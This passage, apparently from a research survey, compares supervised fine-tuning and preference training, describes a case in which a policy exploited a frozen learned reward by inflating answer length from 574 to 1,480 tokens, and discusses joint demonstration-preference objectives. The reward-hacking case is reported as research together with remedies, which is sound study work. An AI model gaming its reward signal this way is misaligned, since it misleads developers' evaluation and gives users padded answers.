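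Preference training without SFT did poorly, especially in mathematics. The base model often replied with a single word or phrase, and it did not learn the required step-by-step format even from 10,000 comparisons. Using less than 10% of the budget for demonstrations before preference training improved scores on the GSM8K mathematics test by 15 to 20%. Raghavendra and colleagues explain that DPO discourages large departures from the starting model, so it helps if SFT has already taught the format.

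The simulations also varied the price of a demonstration from ten times that of a comparison to one-fifth of it. More SFT was worthwhile only with a small budget or when demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons. Developers can get cheap demonstrations from other models, but if those models' outputs lack diversity, the demonstrations will too.

The experiment included models trained only on preferences, which most comparisons of SFT and RLHF lack, but the researchers measured quality, using win rates and accuracy, instead of diversity. A budget that gives the best single answer may not give the best set of 16 answers. The results also cover only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and preference methods that learn from a fixed dataset.

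### How a learned reward came to favour length

A model can exploit a reward inferred from demonstrations in ways that it can't exploit ordinary imitation. Wiliński and colleagues studied this with PARED, their inverse reinforcement learning method, whose reward depends on eight visible features of a response. They fitted the reward, froze it, and used it to train a Qwen2.5-3B model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning.

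The frozen reward gave positive weights to both length and squared length. It had learned that longer answers looked more like demonstrations, but it had no point beyond which an answer became too long. For adult users, the two length terms alone make a 1,480-token answer about ten times as likely, in odds, to count as a demonstration as a 574-token one. (This calculation leaves out how length interacts with the other features.)

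The model exploited the reward by writing longer answers. Their average length grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end of training, the reward ranked a random demonstration above a random model response only 7.6% of the time, so it usually scored the model's long answers as more typical of the demonstrator than the demonstrator's own.

When the researchers refitted the reward during training, the average length stayed near 648 tokens, and the reward ranked the demonstrations above the model's outputs 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Refitting also raised the win rate over the original model from 58.1% to 85.8%. This is good evidence that refitting corrects a shortcut once the model starts to use it, at least for a feature the reward can detect.

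Removing length from the reward worked almost as well, giving a win rate of 83.7% with a frozen reward and 84.6% with refitting. But developers can remove a feature in advance only if they suspect it, and a reward based on a large neural network has no short list of features to inspect. The problem was also much smaller when training began from the original model instead of the SFT model.

### Combining demonstrations and preferences

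Demonstrations and comparisons can make up for each other's weaknesses. Demonstrations show the model the format of a good answer and how often people choose each acceptable option. Comparisons identify bad answers the model is likely to give and can favour answers better than the demonstrator's. Preference training may also help the model handle unfamiliar requests, as Kirk and colleagues found for instruction following.

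Most developers use the sources in sequence, starting with SFT. In the second stage, only the KL penalty directly favors keeping the proportions learned in the first.

An alternative is to learn from both at once. Wiliński and colleagues describe one such method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), which Li, Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2024. It learns a single reward from demonstrations and preferences, and alternates between updating the reward and the model. A simple objective of this type is

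$$\max_r\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{demos}}[\log \pi_r(y)] + w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}[\log \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))]$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy for reward $r$ with a KL penalty towards the SFT model, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected answers, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ gives the Bradley–Terry probability. The weight $w$ is the number of comparisons per demonstration. If 60% of people write A and 60% prefer it to B, the results at $\beta = 0.1$ are:

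| Training | Share of A |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 60% |
| Both at once, one comparison per demonstration | 61% |
| Both at once, three comparisons per demonstration | 63% |
| Both at once, 100 comparisons per demonstration | 95% |
| SFT, then preferences | 98.9% |

Training on both at once preserves the split much better because a small $\beta$ makes the policy very sensitive to the reward. Even a slight increase in A's reward makes the policy give A too often, and training on the demonstrations counteracts this. It does not preserve harmful answers in the same way, since they never appear in the demonstrations. These figures assume perfect optimisation, so a real test would have to compare repeated samples from models trained in each way.

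For tasks with checkable answers, developers can combine demonstrations with an automatic checker rather than with preferences, as VARL does. VARL uses a discriminator partly to give the model less opportunity to exploit weaknesses in the checker.

*Open Problems* cautions that methods for combining different kinds of feedback are sensitive to their assumptions about people. The joint objective assumes that one reward explains both what people write and what they prefer to read. But a colleague might write a conventional speech because it is quick, yet prefer to hear the photocopier story. A model trained on both kinds of feedback would then learn a compromise that depends on how much of each the developers collected.
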